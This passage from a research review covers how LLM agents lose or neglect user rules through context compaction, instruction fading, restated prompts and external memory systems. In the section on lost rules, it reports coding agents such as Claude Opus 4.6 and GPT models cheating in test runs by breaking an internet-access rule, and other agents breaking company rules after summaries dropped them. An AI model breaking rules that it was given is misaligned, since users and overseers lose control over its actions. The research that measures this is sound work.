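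The categories are small. The summaries lost 14 of only 39 instructions about how to work, so 36% is a rough figure. Still, the difference from feature requests is large, and it makes sense because the agent needs to know which feature to build next but can keep building without knowing that the user wanted to review each stage.

### Does the agent break a rule that the summary lost?

A lost rule does harm only if the agent has occasion to break it, so Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, had the user later ask for exactly what the rule prohibited. Five of the nine tasks used company rules that a model couldn't guess, such as a ban on sending email outside the company. The other four used general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number.

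None of the seven models broke a rule while the rule was in the context. After one summary, they broke it in 30% of cases, and the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for the company rules and by 6 for the safety norms, which models tend to follow without being told to. When Chen never gave the rule, the models did the prohibited thing 47% of the time.

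Editing the summary gives the best evidence that the missing rule causes the violation. GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, but never when the rule was put back into the same summary. GLM-5.1's good record in the main test also came from its summaries. On the company rules, it committed violations in 7% of cases when continuing from its own summaries and 53% when continuing from DeepSeek's.

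These histories were only a few thousand tokens long, and the summaries had a tight word limit. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived dropped from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The 30% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often violations would occur with a longer summary.

Salle and colleagues found a much weaker link in tasks where nobody asked the agent to break the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 12 runs on the two main programs. In 10 of them it did so before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so lost rules can't explain those cases. The GPT models cheated in 21 runs on these programs, but in only 1 of them before the first compaction. In 15 of the 21, the latest summary had dropped the rule that the agent broke.

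That timing isn't good evidence of cause either, because the GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules anyway. A fairer comparison excluded runs that had cheated before their first compaction and counted each rule separately after every compaction. In it, the agent broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. A difference that small could easily be chance, and all 26 violations were of the internet rule.

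The real coding sessions gave a similar result. Among requirements that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that summaries had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that summaries had kept (19%), a difference that could also be due to chance. Half of the dropped requirements never came up again.

The two studies are compatible. Chen's shows that losing a rule matters when the user asks for something the rule prohibits, while Salle and colleagues' data contain too few violations to show how much the loss matters in ordinary work. The accounting agent might lose the rule about emailing suppliers, work for 19 months without harm, and then break the rule in month 20.

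### A separate list of rules

Asking the summariser to preserve rules helps, but not enough. Wang and colleagues tested Anthropic's prompt with an added instruction to state every lasting constraint. In the chat setting, retention rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

They then used a separate small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to record the user's lasting rules, instead of relying on the summariser to preserve them. The model reads each user message as it arrives and adds any new lasting rule to a list. It is also given the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret a request such as "do that going forward". After each compaction, the scaffold attaches the list to the end of the summary.

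The list contained 93.7% of the rules in the tool-use setting, 95.1% in research and 90.3% in chat. To test whether the model followed the rules, the researchers had it choose between two responses, only one of which followed the rule. With the summary alone, the model chose the right response about 54% of the time in each setting, barely better than guessing. With the list attached, it did so 93% to 96% of the time. Extraction took less than 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens even in the chats, which had the most user messages.

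The test suited the extractor because each rule began "For the rest of this session", and the extractor's prompt limits it to rules that clearly outlast the current task. Yue's instruction applied to one task and had no such opening, so the extractor might have skipped it. The procedure adds rules and avoids duplicates, but it has no step for removing a rule the user has withdrawn. If the owner later lets the accounting agent email suppliers freely, the old ban could remain on the list.

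A developer who already knows the rules doesn't need an extractor. Chen copied the rule word for word into the new context after each compaction, which took about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero for all seven models. Rules in the system prompt also survived compaction in Chen's tests, because the scaffold carried that prompt over unchanged. When the same company rules came from an ordinary user message, violations rose by 50 points after compaction.

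### Rules that fade while still in the context

A rule can also lose its influence even when no summary has removed it. Wang and colleagues measured this as a by-product of their test when they asked gpt-oss-120b the same two-option questions with the full history in its context.

| Setting | No rule | Rule at the start of the full history | Rule just before the question, after a summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
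| Tools | 46.1% | 65.1% | 98.4% |
| Research | 49.1% | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| Chat | 51.2% | 59.2% | 94.4% |

The model could follow the rules, but it did so much less often when 100,000 tokens separated them from the question. The last column combines a nearby rule with a short context, so the table can't separate the effects of distance and length. Questions with fixed options may also exaggerate the problem. On six of the rules, when the model could write freely and call tools, it complied 73.4% of the time with the full history, compared with 27.8% without the rule.

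*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models keep following a user's rules through simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user gave one rule in the first message, models' accuracy in following it fell by 26% on average by the last turn. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%. Average accuracy fell by 63% when the user gave three rules one after another. Most of the 11 models were open-weight. The software cut off old turns if a conversation outgrew a model's context window, which may account for some of the loss.

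In some conversations, the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns. Accuracy returned to about its first-turn level after each change, then fell again, faster than before. The recovery suggests that accuracy depends on the time since the user stated the rule, not just on the length of the conversation.

Coding agents can start to neglect a rule within a short session. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 sessions of Claude Code, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A file that the agent reads at the start included an instruction to begin every function (a named block of code) with a particular comment. The odds that the agent included the comment fell by about 5.6% with each function it wrote. If compliance started at 90%, a steady fall at that rate would bring it to about 79% after 15 more functions.

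The actual decline was concentrated in the first three or four functions rather than steady, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and hadn't planned to test for it. The typical session lasted only 14 turns, though, and the rule was trivial to follow, so a full context window and a misunderstanding are both unlikely explanations.

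Instructions may lose influence because the model's own earlier output gradually outweighs them. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) reports that, as a context grows, models give more attention to their previous responses and less to the system prompt. Once an agent has left out the required comment, its context contains an example of a function without it. This would resemble self-conditioning, except that the earlier mistake is a broken rule rather than a wrong sum.

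Agents also ignore many written rules for reasons that may be unrelated to fading. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 instructions from such files against the changes that coding agents made in public software projects. Average compliance was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either always or never. If fading were the cause, agents would follow many rules at first and break them later.

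## Does restating everything in one clean prompt restore accuracy?

One clean prompt restores most of the lost accuracy when the user's messages contain everything the task needs. In a 2025 experiment, models scored 39% lower when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns, but only 5% lower when they received all the pieces at once. Two of the models also got a full restatement at the end of the old conversation, but recovered only about half of the loss, so removing the history also matters.

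Restoring accuracy with a clean prompt is harder on long jobs, because some of what the next step needs comes from the agent's own work. If the agent has calculated a closing balance incorrectly, for example, the clean prompt repeats the wrong figure and omits the work that contains the mistake.

A *consolidated context* is one fresh prompt that states all the information still needed, without the history that produced it. A model, a user or an ordinary program can write it. In compaction, for example, a model writes a summary. Other methods keep the needed text verbatim and delete some of the rest.

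### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

For *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of about 600 instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

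The tasks were writing code, database queries and tool calls, solving maths problems, describing tables, and summarising documents. Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms. When all the pieces were listed in a single prompt, scores were 95.1% of those with the original wording, so splitting the instruction lost little information. When the pieces were spread over several turns, scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4o dropped from 93.8% to 67.9% on maths and from 93.6% to 42.3% on database queries.

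The scoring slightly favoured the conversations, because Laban and colleagues counted a model's best answer from any turn. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much accuracy as the other models.

Models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those early answers. An agent with complete instructions from the start has less reason to guess, so it would probably lose less than 39%.

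### Lower ability or less consistency?

Laban and colleagues divided the loss into a drop in *aptitude* and a rise in *unreliability*. Aptitude is a model's 90th-percentile score over ten runs of the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, which left good and bad runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart. The gap was still around 30 points with the deliberate randomness in the models' output turned off.

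This split depends partly on the measure. Four of the six tasks score an answer as either 0 or 100. If a model succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs, its 90th percentile is 100 and its 10th is 0. A model that goes from ten successes to five therefore shows no loss of aptitude, and the whole decline counts as unreliability. The result shows that models could still solve many of the problems some of the time, but not that their usual ability was nearly intact.

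### How newer models do

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a version of the same test on five models. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 percentage points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. GPT-4o's average loss in the 2025 results works out at 28.4 points, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Within the new study, Luna and Grok lost less than GPT-4o but still a good deal. Neither retest includes GPT-6.

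The gap also remains when a system searches documents before it answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) attributes part of the gap to the search, which finds different passages when the question arrives in pieces.

Training can narrow the gap even when prompts aren't rewritten. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to answer at the end of a conversation as they would have answered a single full prompt. The models' maths scores in conversations rose to between 92% and 100% of their single-prompt scores. Each model served as its own teacher, so it must already have had the ability.

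### Restating without removing the history

Laban and colleagues also tried restating the pieces while keeping the old conversation in the context. The table gives average scores on the four tasks whose answers are graded as right or wrong.

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pieces in one prompt | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4% | 59.1% |
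| Same, then a final message restating all of them | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The final message in the third row contains the same information as the single prompt in the first. The only difference is the conversation before it, which lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 18 points and GPT-4o's by 14. Users would also struggle to copy this method, because they don't know which message will be the last. A reminder alone worked for Serval's counter, but that model had to keep track of only one number.

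Li and colleagues made the opposite change, keeping the user's messages in pieces and replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". The average score rose from 55.0% to 57.7%, a gain equal to about a seventh of the average gap between whole and split instructions. On a smaller sample, filler as long as the original replies gave nearly the same gain as "Acknowledged", so the gain probably didn't come from shortening the context.

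Although the average effect was small, scores rose by 22 points on tool calls and fell by 13 on code, perhaps because the old replies contained drafts worth keeping. On tasks with right or wrong answers, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results would have flipped in any rerun. When the researchers tested each of 60 edits of single replies three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time.

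So a model's earlier replies can do harm, but deleting all of them also throws away useful work.

### Restarting when the model becomes unsure

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025) automated the restating of a conversation in *ERGO*. Their software measures the model's uncertainty about each token it writes. If the average uncertainty jumps from one turn to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt. A new copy of the model answers that prompt without the earlier conversation in its context, and the conversation continues from there.

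On five of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o averaged 79% with all the information in one prompt, 51% with it spread over several turns, and 74% with automatic restarts. The restarts recovered about four fifths of the loss. This may be a slight overestimate, because Khalid and colleagues took the first two figures from Laban and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning those conditions.

The timing of a restart seems to matter. In a small test with Llama 3.1 8B, restarts triggered by uncertainty raised accuracy on tool calls by 12.5 points, compared with 8.5 points for restarts after every five pieces, and fewer of them were needed. But rewriting the prompt can lose details. Llama's score for describing tables fell from 13.3 to 12.3, and Khalid and colleagues report that it had trouble rewriting prompts containing whole tables.

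The rewriting step receives only the user's messages, so the new prompt leaves out both the model's earlier mistakes and its correct results. Losing the correct results does no harm in these tests, where the user supplies every fact, but an accounting agent would lose the closing balance it had calculated.

### Copying out the evidence first

Du and colleagues, who showed that a long input can worsen a model's performance even when the model can recite the evidence, also tested a remedy. The model first copies out the relevant parts of a long text. It then gets a new, short prompt containing only that copy and the question.

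They tried this with Mistral 7B on school maths problems, with essays as filler between the evidence and the question.

| Tokens of filler | Direct answer | Copy first, then solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Copying first prevented most of the decline in accuracy. It also raised accuracy by almost 6 points when there was no filler to remove, so a little of the benefit must come from something other than a shorter context, such as a second look at the problem.

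The gains were smaller for GPT-4o on RULER, the long-context test with harder question-answering tasks. On the harder of two tasks, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, the largest improvement, and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000. On the easier task, copying made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

The method only works if the model copies everything it needs. Du and colleagues left the small open models out of the RULER results because those models failed to find the evidence and so did worse with the method than when they answered directly. Suppose the accounting agent has to total the bank charges for 19 months and copies out all but one. Nothing in the short prompt would show that a charge is missing, so the model would have no reason to look for it.

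### Deleting old tool results

Coding agents collect a lot of text that they may never need again. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, found that tool results such as file contents and test logs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn. They tested *masking*, which replaces old tool results with a short note that the text has been left out. Masking keeps the model's reasoning and actions in the context, whereas the sliding window that helped in the running-sum task does not.

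Agents attempted 500 software repairs with the full history, with tool results masked except those from roughly the last ten turns, or with model-written summaries of older turns. Each cell shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Old results masked | Older turns summarised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
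| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five cases. Its effect on the solve rate was too small to distinguish from chance except in the last row, where the rate fell 4 points with masking and 9 with summarising. The main benefit is therefore lower cost at about the same accuracy, though not necessarily for every model.

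The number of turns to keep also depends on the scaffold. Keeping ten worked well in SWE-agent, but in another scaffold, OpenHands, performance dropped sharply until the researchers raised the number to 58. They suspect OpenHands needs more turns because it keeps failed attempts in the history, so the last ten contain less useful material.

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports a clearer gain. In an internal test of agents that search for information, clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding a memory tool brought the gain to 39%. Anthropic doesn't give the starting score, so 29% could mean a rise from 20% to 26% or from 70% to 90%. In a separate 100-turn web search test, clearing reduced token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks on which they would otherwise have run out of room. If some agents in the first test also ran out of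 room, part of the 29% gain came from letting them finish.

Both methods assume that the agent can call the tool again and get the same result. This is true of a ledger from month 4, which nobody should be changing, but not of an exchange rate, a search page or a file that the agent has since edited.

### Choosing what to delete first

Masking removes content from the context by age, so it can remove a file the agent is still using. In Semenov and Dorofeev's *Beyond Compaction* (2026), the agent labels each stretch of its work as it goes, either as exploration, such as reading files, or as action, such as editing them. For each action, it also names the explorations it relied on.

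When the context exceeds a set size, an ordinary program deletes the oldest finished action first. It deletes an exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it. Within each stretch of context, it deletes long search results before file contents, and deletes the whole stretch only as a last resort. It never deletes the user's messages, so a rule against emailing suppliers would stay in the context word for word.

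An agent using GPT-5.4 with a limit of 80,000 tokens worked through all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session that processed more than 80 million tokens. It solved 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own fresh session. The two setups also differed by 3 points or less on three other benchmarks.

This is good evidence that earlier work doesn't have to hurt performance on later work. We can't learn much from it about whether the program keeps the right things, because the 89 tasks are independent and an agent that forgot every earlier task could score just as well.

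A small case study on the Linux kernel did use dependent tasks. The agent with ordinary compaction had to search the code again to connect its second task to its first. The agent with labelled deletion still had the details, but it later got stuck in a loop and needed a person's help. In the main benchmarks, agents with a limit of about 50,000 tokens were just as accurate but took up to twice as long, because they reread code that the program had deleted.

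Deleting actions first assumes that their effects are still visible somewhere, which is true of a saved report but may not be true of an email. If the accounting agent emailed a supplier in month 12 and can't read its sent mail, it could later email the supplier again. Clearing only tool results avoids this problem because, as Anthropic explains, it keeps the record of the call.

### A clean prompt for month 20

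At the start of month 20, the accounting agent's context holds 147,500 tokens. A clean prompt in its place must give the task, the progress so far, the opening balance, the bookkeeping decisions, the user's rules, any unfinished business, and a way back to the old records:

> Reconcile the ledger with the bank statement for month 20. Months 1 to 19 are finished.
>
> The opening balance is $15,200.
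>
> Book bank charges under office costs.
>
> Don't email any supplier without my approval.
>
> The bank charged us $45 twice in month 18 and has promised a refund. Check whether it has arrived.
>
> The accounts folder has a statement, a ledger and a report for every month. Open them if you need an older figure.
>
> Report the opening balance, the net movement, the closing balance, and any payment that appears in only one of the two records.

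This takes up roughly 5,000 tokens, including the tool descriptions. The refund is as easy to lose without noticing as the rule about emails, because nothing in the month 20 statement shows why $45 matters.

The opening balance is the most dangerous line in the clean prompt. Suppose the correct balance is $15,200, but the agent's own report for month 19 gives $14,840 because of its $360 error in month 3. Restating the correct balance would end the cascade, but restating $14,840 would continue it and make the error harder to spot. The agent could have found the bad sum from month 3 in the full history, whereas the clean prompt contains only $14,840, stated as a fact.

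Even if the new context includes a wrong balance, the agent may make fewer new errors because the context is short and no longer contains 17 wrong closing balances.

The same danger arises whenever a model that has already made an error writes its own clean prompt. It will probably copy the balance from its latest report, and it may restate an assumption as a decision. A scaffold can limit the risk by copying the user's rules word for word and having a program calculate the balance. Adding the 19 reported movements to the first opening balance of $10,000 would give $15,200 and reveal the error. It wouldn't reveal a payment the agent had overlooked, because the reported movement for that month would also be wrong. Finding the payment would require checking the bank statement.

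A correct prompt can still omit details the user needs later, as any summary can, because its writer can't know what the user will ask. When the supplier disputes the month 4 invoice halfway through month 20, the agent can look up the amount only because the folder exists and the prompt mentions it.

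## Does memory outside the context window solve the problem?

Memory outside the context window stops information from disappearing, but the agent still has to store it correctly, look for it and find it. In a 2026 test on chains of dependent tasks, an agent solved 29.6% of the subtasks when it could search its saved history and 30.3% when the whole history was in its context. External memory helps most when the history is too long for the window, or when a program does work that the model would otherwise do in its context.

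*External memory* is information that an agent keeps in files, databases or programs outside the context and reads back when needed. A partly repaired software project counts, which is why agents could finish late repairs from a short summary. But storage alone isn't enough. Scores didn't rise when Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file during compaction.

### Storing month 4

Suppose month 4 of the accounts closes at $12,100 and includes an invoice for $410. At the end of the month, the agent calls a tool to add a line such as "Month 4 closed at $12,100" to a notes file. Later, the agent opens the file to read the line, or the scaffold pastes the file into each new context. The notes preserve the invoice only if the agent recorded it too.

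A searchable store can keep everything. The scaffold saves each message, or each fact it extracts from one, as a separate record. When the supplier disputes the invoice, the agent writes a query, and the software returns the closest records. Some stores match records to the query by shared words. Others turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and find the records whose numbers are similar to the query's.

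A program can also keep the running balance. The agent reports that month 4's net movement was −$300, and the program updates the stored balance from $12,400 to $12,100. It then puts the new balance into the prompt for month 5, so the model never has to calculate or copy a balance.

Finally, the agent can hand the reading to a sub-agent, usually another copy of the model with an empty context. The main agent asks for the amount of the disputed invoice, and the sub-agent reads 6,000 tokens of records and returns "$410". *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines such a call as pausing the main context, starting a new one from the question, and returning only the answer. The call keeps almost 6,000 tokens out of the main context, but the main agent can't see whether the sub-agent read the wrong line.

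### An operating system for the context

The comparison with a computer's memory comes from *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). An operating system moves data between a computer's small, fast memory and its large, slow disk, so programs can run as if the fast memory were bigger. In MemGPT, the context corresponds to the fast memory and a set of databases corresponds to the disk.

When the context is about 70% full, the scaffold inserts a warning. The model can then save important information, either to a block of notes that stays in the context or to a searchable archive. When the context is full, the scaffold removes about half a window's worth of old messages and updates a running summary. The removed messages stay in a database that the model can search with a function call.

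GPT-4 correctly answered 32.1% of questions about earlier conversations when it used a summary of them, and 92.5% when it used MemGPT. The comparison somewhat favors MemGPT, because its prompt called for a best guess, while the summary prompt called for the reply "NO ANSWER" if the model lacked information.

Another test required dependent lookups among 140 pairs of random codes, where the value found for one code could be the next code to look up. All the pairs fitted into GPT-4's context, yet without MemGPT its accuracy fell to zero by the third extra lookup. With MemGPT, its accuracy stayed level through four extra lookups. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 got worse from the second extra lookup even with MemGPT, because they stopped searching too soon. These models are long out of date, but *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes several later systems built on the same comparison.

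### The input as a variable

MemGPT brings stored text back into the model's context. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep even the user's input out of the context. Their scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python program and gives the model only the input's length, its opening text and instructions for accessing it.

The model then writes code to inspect the variable, split it up and search it. The code can also call a language model on each piece in a loop and store the replies in more variables. Only a short extract of what the code prints goes back into the main context. The final answer can also be a variable, so it can be longer than the model could write in one go.

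The table gives scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini handling the calls on pieces of the input.

| Method | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Input length in tokens* | *6–11 million* | *131,000* | *32,000* |
| Whole input in the context | too long | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that summarises when full | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, with the input in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
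| Input as a variable, no further model calls | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Input as a variable, with model calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

Salle and colleagues cite the summarising agent's scores of 70.5 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs when discussing the limits of compaction. A BrowseComp-Plus question comes with 1,000 documents, but the answer depends on only a few of them, so a summary can drop nearly everything without losing the answer. In OOLONG-Pairs, the model must compare nearly every entry with every other. If the accounting agent had to check 1,000 payments for possible duplicates, it would have to compare 499,500 pairs, and a summary that dropped any payment could hide a duplicate.

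However, the agent's score of 0.1 is weak evidence against summaries. The input was only 32,000 tokens, GPT-5's window held 272,000, and the agent summarised only when its context was full, so it probably never summarised. GPT-5 also scored 0.1 with the whole input in its context. The difficulty was working through so many pairs, which a program can do with a nested loop. Putting the input in a file was enough for BrowseComp-Plus but not for OOLONG-Pairs, so tasks of that kind need more than moving text out of the context.

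The method depends on the model's skill at programming. Small models without this skill struggled, and Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its prompt. Letting the called models make further calls raised GPT-5's OOLONG-Pairs score to 76.0, but it often made Qwen3-Coder perform worse, as its coding errors then occurred in the inner calls as well.

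### Checked answers in a dictionary

The same paper includes a test on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose parts rely on each other's answers. In one version, GPT-5.2 received detailed hints about how to organise the work. A model first lists the parts and what each one needs. The program then sends each part to a fresh context, along with the exact earlier answers it depends on. It stores a new answer in a dictionary only after a check, such as rewording the question and seeing whether the two replies agree.

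| GPT-5.2 setup | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Model alone, similar hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive, with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The full setup did best overall, and hints without a program to carry them out made the model worse. But most of the gain came from logic and chess. In maths, the model alone with hints beat the full setup, and the recursive version without hints did very badly. Scores in logic and chess were already high before the hints introduced the dictionary, so those tasks may suit any model that can run code. Running the full setup with and without the stored answers would show how much they contribute.

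### A model that clears its own context

In these systems the scaffold controls what stays in the context. In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to control this itself.

The StateLM model works through a long document by repeatedly searching for a passage, reading it, writing the important facts in a notebook, and deleting the passage from its context, leaving a short marker in its place. To teach the model to do this, its developers collected about 3,300 runs by Claude Opus 4.1 and kept those that reached the right answer and deleted text promptly. Some versions then had a round of reinforcement learning, which improved them slightly.

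The table compares the 14-billion-weight StateLM, before reinforcement learning, with the Qwen3 model it started from.

| Test | Average input | Qwen3-14B | StateLM-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NovelQA (questions about novels) | 119,000 tokens | 77.9% | 84.2% |
| ∞Bench (questions about long texts) | 189,000 tokens | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| LongMemEval-S (questions about past chats) | 115,000 tokens | 54.1% | 64.4% |
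| BrowseComp-Plus | 552,000 tokens | 5.5% | 51.3% |

StateLM used a context of 32,000 tokens in the first three tests, a quarter the size of Qwen3's. The huge gap in the last test is less impressive because the input was over four times the size of Qwen3's window, and StateLM could search it. When the text fit in Qwen3's window, clearing the context could do slight harm. The smallest Qwen3 model found every hidden sentence in 64,000 tokens of text, while the StateLM version, without its search tool, found 95.6%. At a million tokens, the same two models found 3.3% and 53.9%.

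Without special training, Qwen3-14B correctly answered no more than about 30% of the questions about documents, even with the same tools and detailed instructions. Its context often overflowed. But a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights and a bigger window, also without special training, scored 67.0% on past chats and 55.3% on BrowseComp-Plus with these tools, better than the trained 14B model. Special training may therefore matter mainly for small models.

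Liu and colleagues also examined StateLM's failures, though they don't report how common each kind was. The search tool matched keywords, so it often missed evidence worded differently from the question. The model sometimes wrote tool calls in the wrong format, especially in long runs. The markers left by deletions piled up, and sometimes the model deleted text too late to keep the context window from overflowing.

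All four tests use questions about a fixed text, so a model that leaves something out of its notes can always reread the text.

### Storing the model's internal record

Reading old text back in takes time because the model has to process it again. The KVMEM system from Chai and colleagues instead stores what the model computed the first time. For every token, a model computes a *key*, which determines how much weight the token gets when the model processes later tokens, and a *value*, the information it contributes to them. KVMEM moves the keys and values to ordinary memory or disk when the graphics processor's memory is full.

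It divides the history into blocks of 32 tokens and keeps an average key for each. At every step of the agent's loop, it compares the current input with these averages and reloads the best-matching blocks in their original order, with their position numbers adjusted. The beginning and the most recent part of the history always stay in the context window. Retrieval is automatic, so the model doesn't have to identify when older information is needed.

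On LongMemEval-S, Qwen3.6-27B answered 86.6% of questions correctly with the full history and 85.6% with KVMEM, which showed it at most 32,000 tokens at a time. With a summary alone, it answered 45.6% correctly. Adding a text search to the summary raised this to 86.2%, but the model took 27 seconds to start answering, compared with half a second with KVMEM.

KVMEM did better than the summary with text search on simulated agent histories, both at up to 256,000 tokens (60.9% against 47.5%) and at a million tokens (50% against 42%). On real software tasks, an agent succeeded in 31 of 64 runs with KVMEM and 28 of 64 with ordinary compaction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

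The system can still pick the wrong blocks, and storing a history of 10 million tokens takes 324 gibibytes of disk. The system also needs access to the model's inner workings, so developers can't add it to a commercial model they reach only through a company's interface.

### Against a plain long context

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks in which later work depends on earlier work. Its 701 tasks have about seven subtasks each, spread over separate sessions. An agent might buy a television in one session and have to choose a stand that fits it in a later one. Other tasks involve planning a group trip, narrowing down a web search, and proving a result in mathematics or physics step by step. Agents that score almost perfectly on tests of recalling past conversations completed few of these tasks.

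In *Leto*, Chen and Paracha (2026) used the MemoryArena benchmark to compare several kinds of external memory with the benchmark's own agent, which ran on GPT-5 mini and kept its full history in the context. The figures are averages across the five types of task.

| What the agent had | Subtasks solved | Tasks with the final subtask solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 23.4% | 10.6% |
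| Full history in the context | 30.3% | 14.8% |
| Search over the saved history | 29.6% | 16.2% |
| Mem0, a store of extracted facts | 27.0% | 14.8% |

Having some record of earlier sessions clearly helped, but external memory had no general advantage over a long context. The search method's lead in the last column comes almost entirely from the web-search tasks, where it solved the final subtask in 30 of 221 cases. The agent solved it in 7 cases with the full history and in 18 with no history. These tasks also produce the longest records, about 122,000 tokens on average, compared with 14,000 to 42,000 for the others. On the tasks with shorter records, the full history did better than the search method in shopping and physics and slightly worse in mathematics. This fits the idea that searching a history helps once it is long enough to hurt performance when included in full, although the tasks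 also differ in other ways.

Chen and Paracha tested their own system, Leto, which outperformed the other memory systems overall. Its advantage over using no memory grew as the chain got longer.

Some tasks are too hard for memory to make much difference. *Harness the Memory* (2026) tested many kinds of memory store with the small model Qwen3-8B on the travel tasks. All of them scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with credit for partly correct plans.

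### Stored but not used

An agent can't search its memory for something it doesn't know is there. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "memory blindness". It particularly affects rules and preferences, which users rarely repeat. If a user who once mentioned using a wheelchair asks for a hotel near the station, a search for similar text will return notes about hotels and stations rather than the wheelchair, and the agent may book a room the user can't get into.

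Leto deals with this by writing a short profile of the user before any request arrives and including it with every request. In the PrefEval test, the user states a preference and, after ten unrelated turns, makes a request to which it applies. The agent respected the preference in 60.5% of cases with Leto and 44.2% with the next-best memory system. With the full conversation in its context, including the preference, it did so in only 3.3%.

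The agent often failed to follow a preference even when it had been retrieved. When the text supplied by Leto appeared to contain the preference, the agent followed it 64% of the time, compared with 32% to 56% for the other systems. The check for whether the text contained the preference was crude, since it only counted shared words.

Search can also return the wrong record. Zahn and Chana tested this with a collection of nearly identical facts, such as how strongly the same drug acts on two different targets. Embedding search ranked the right fact first only 20% of the time, while looking facts up by an exact key, such as the drug and target together, was right every time. Similarly, an agent searching through twenty invoices from one supplier could retrieve the wrong one. Looking up the invoice by its number would avoid this, but only if the agent knows the number.

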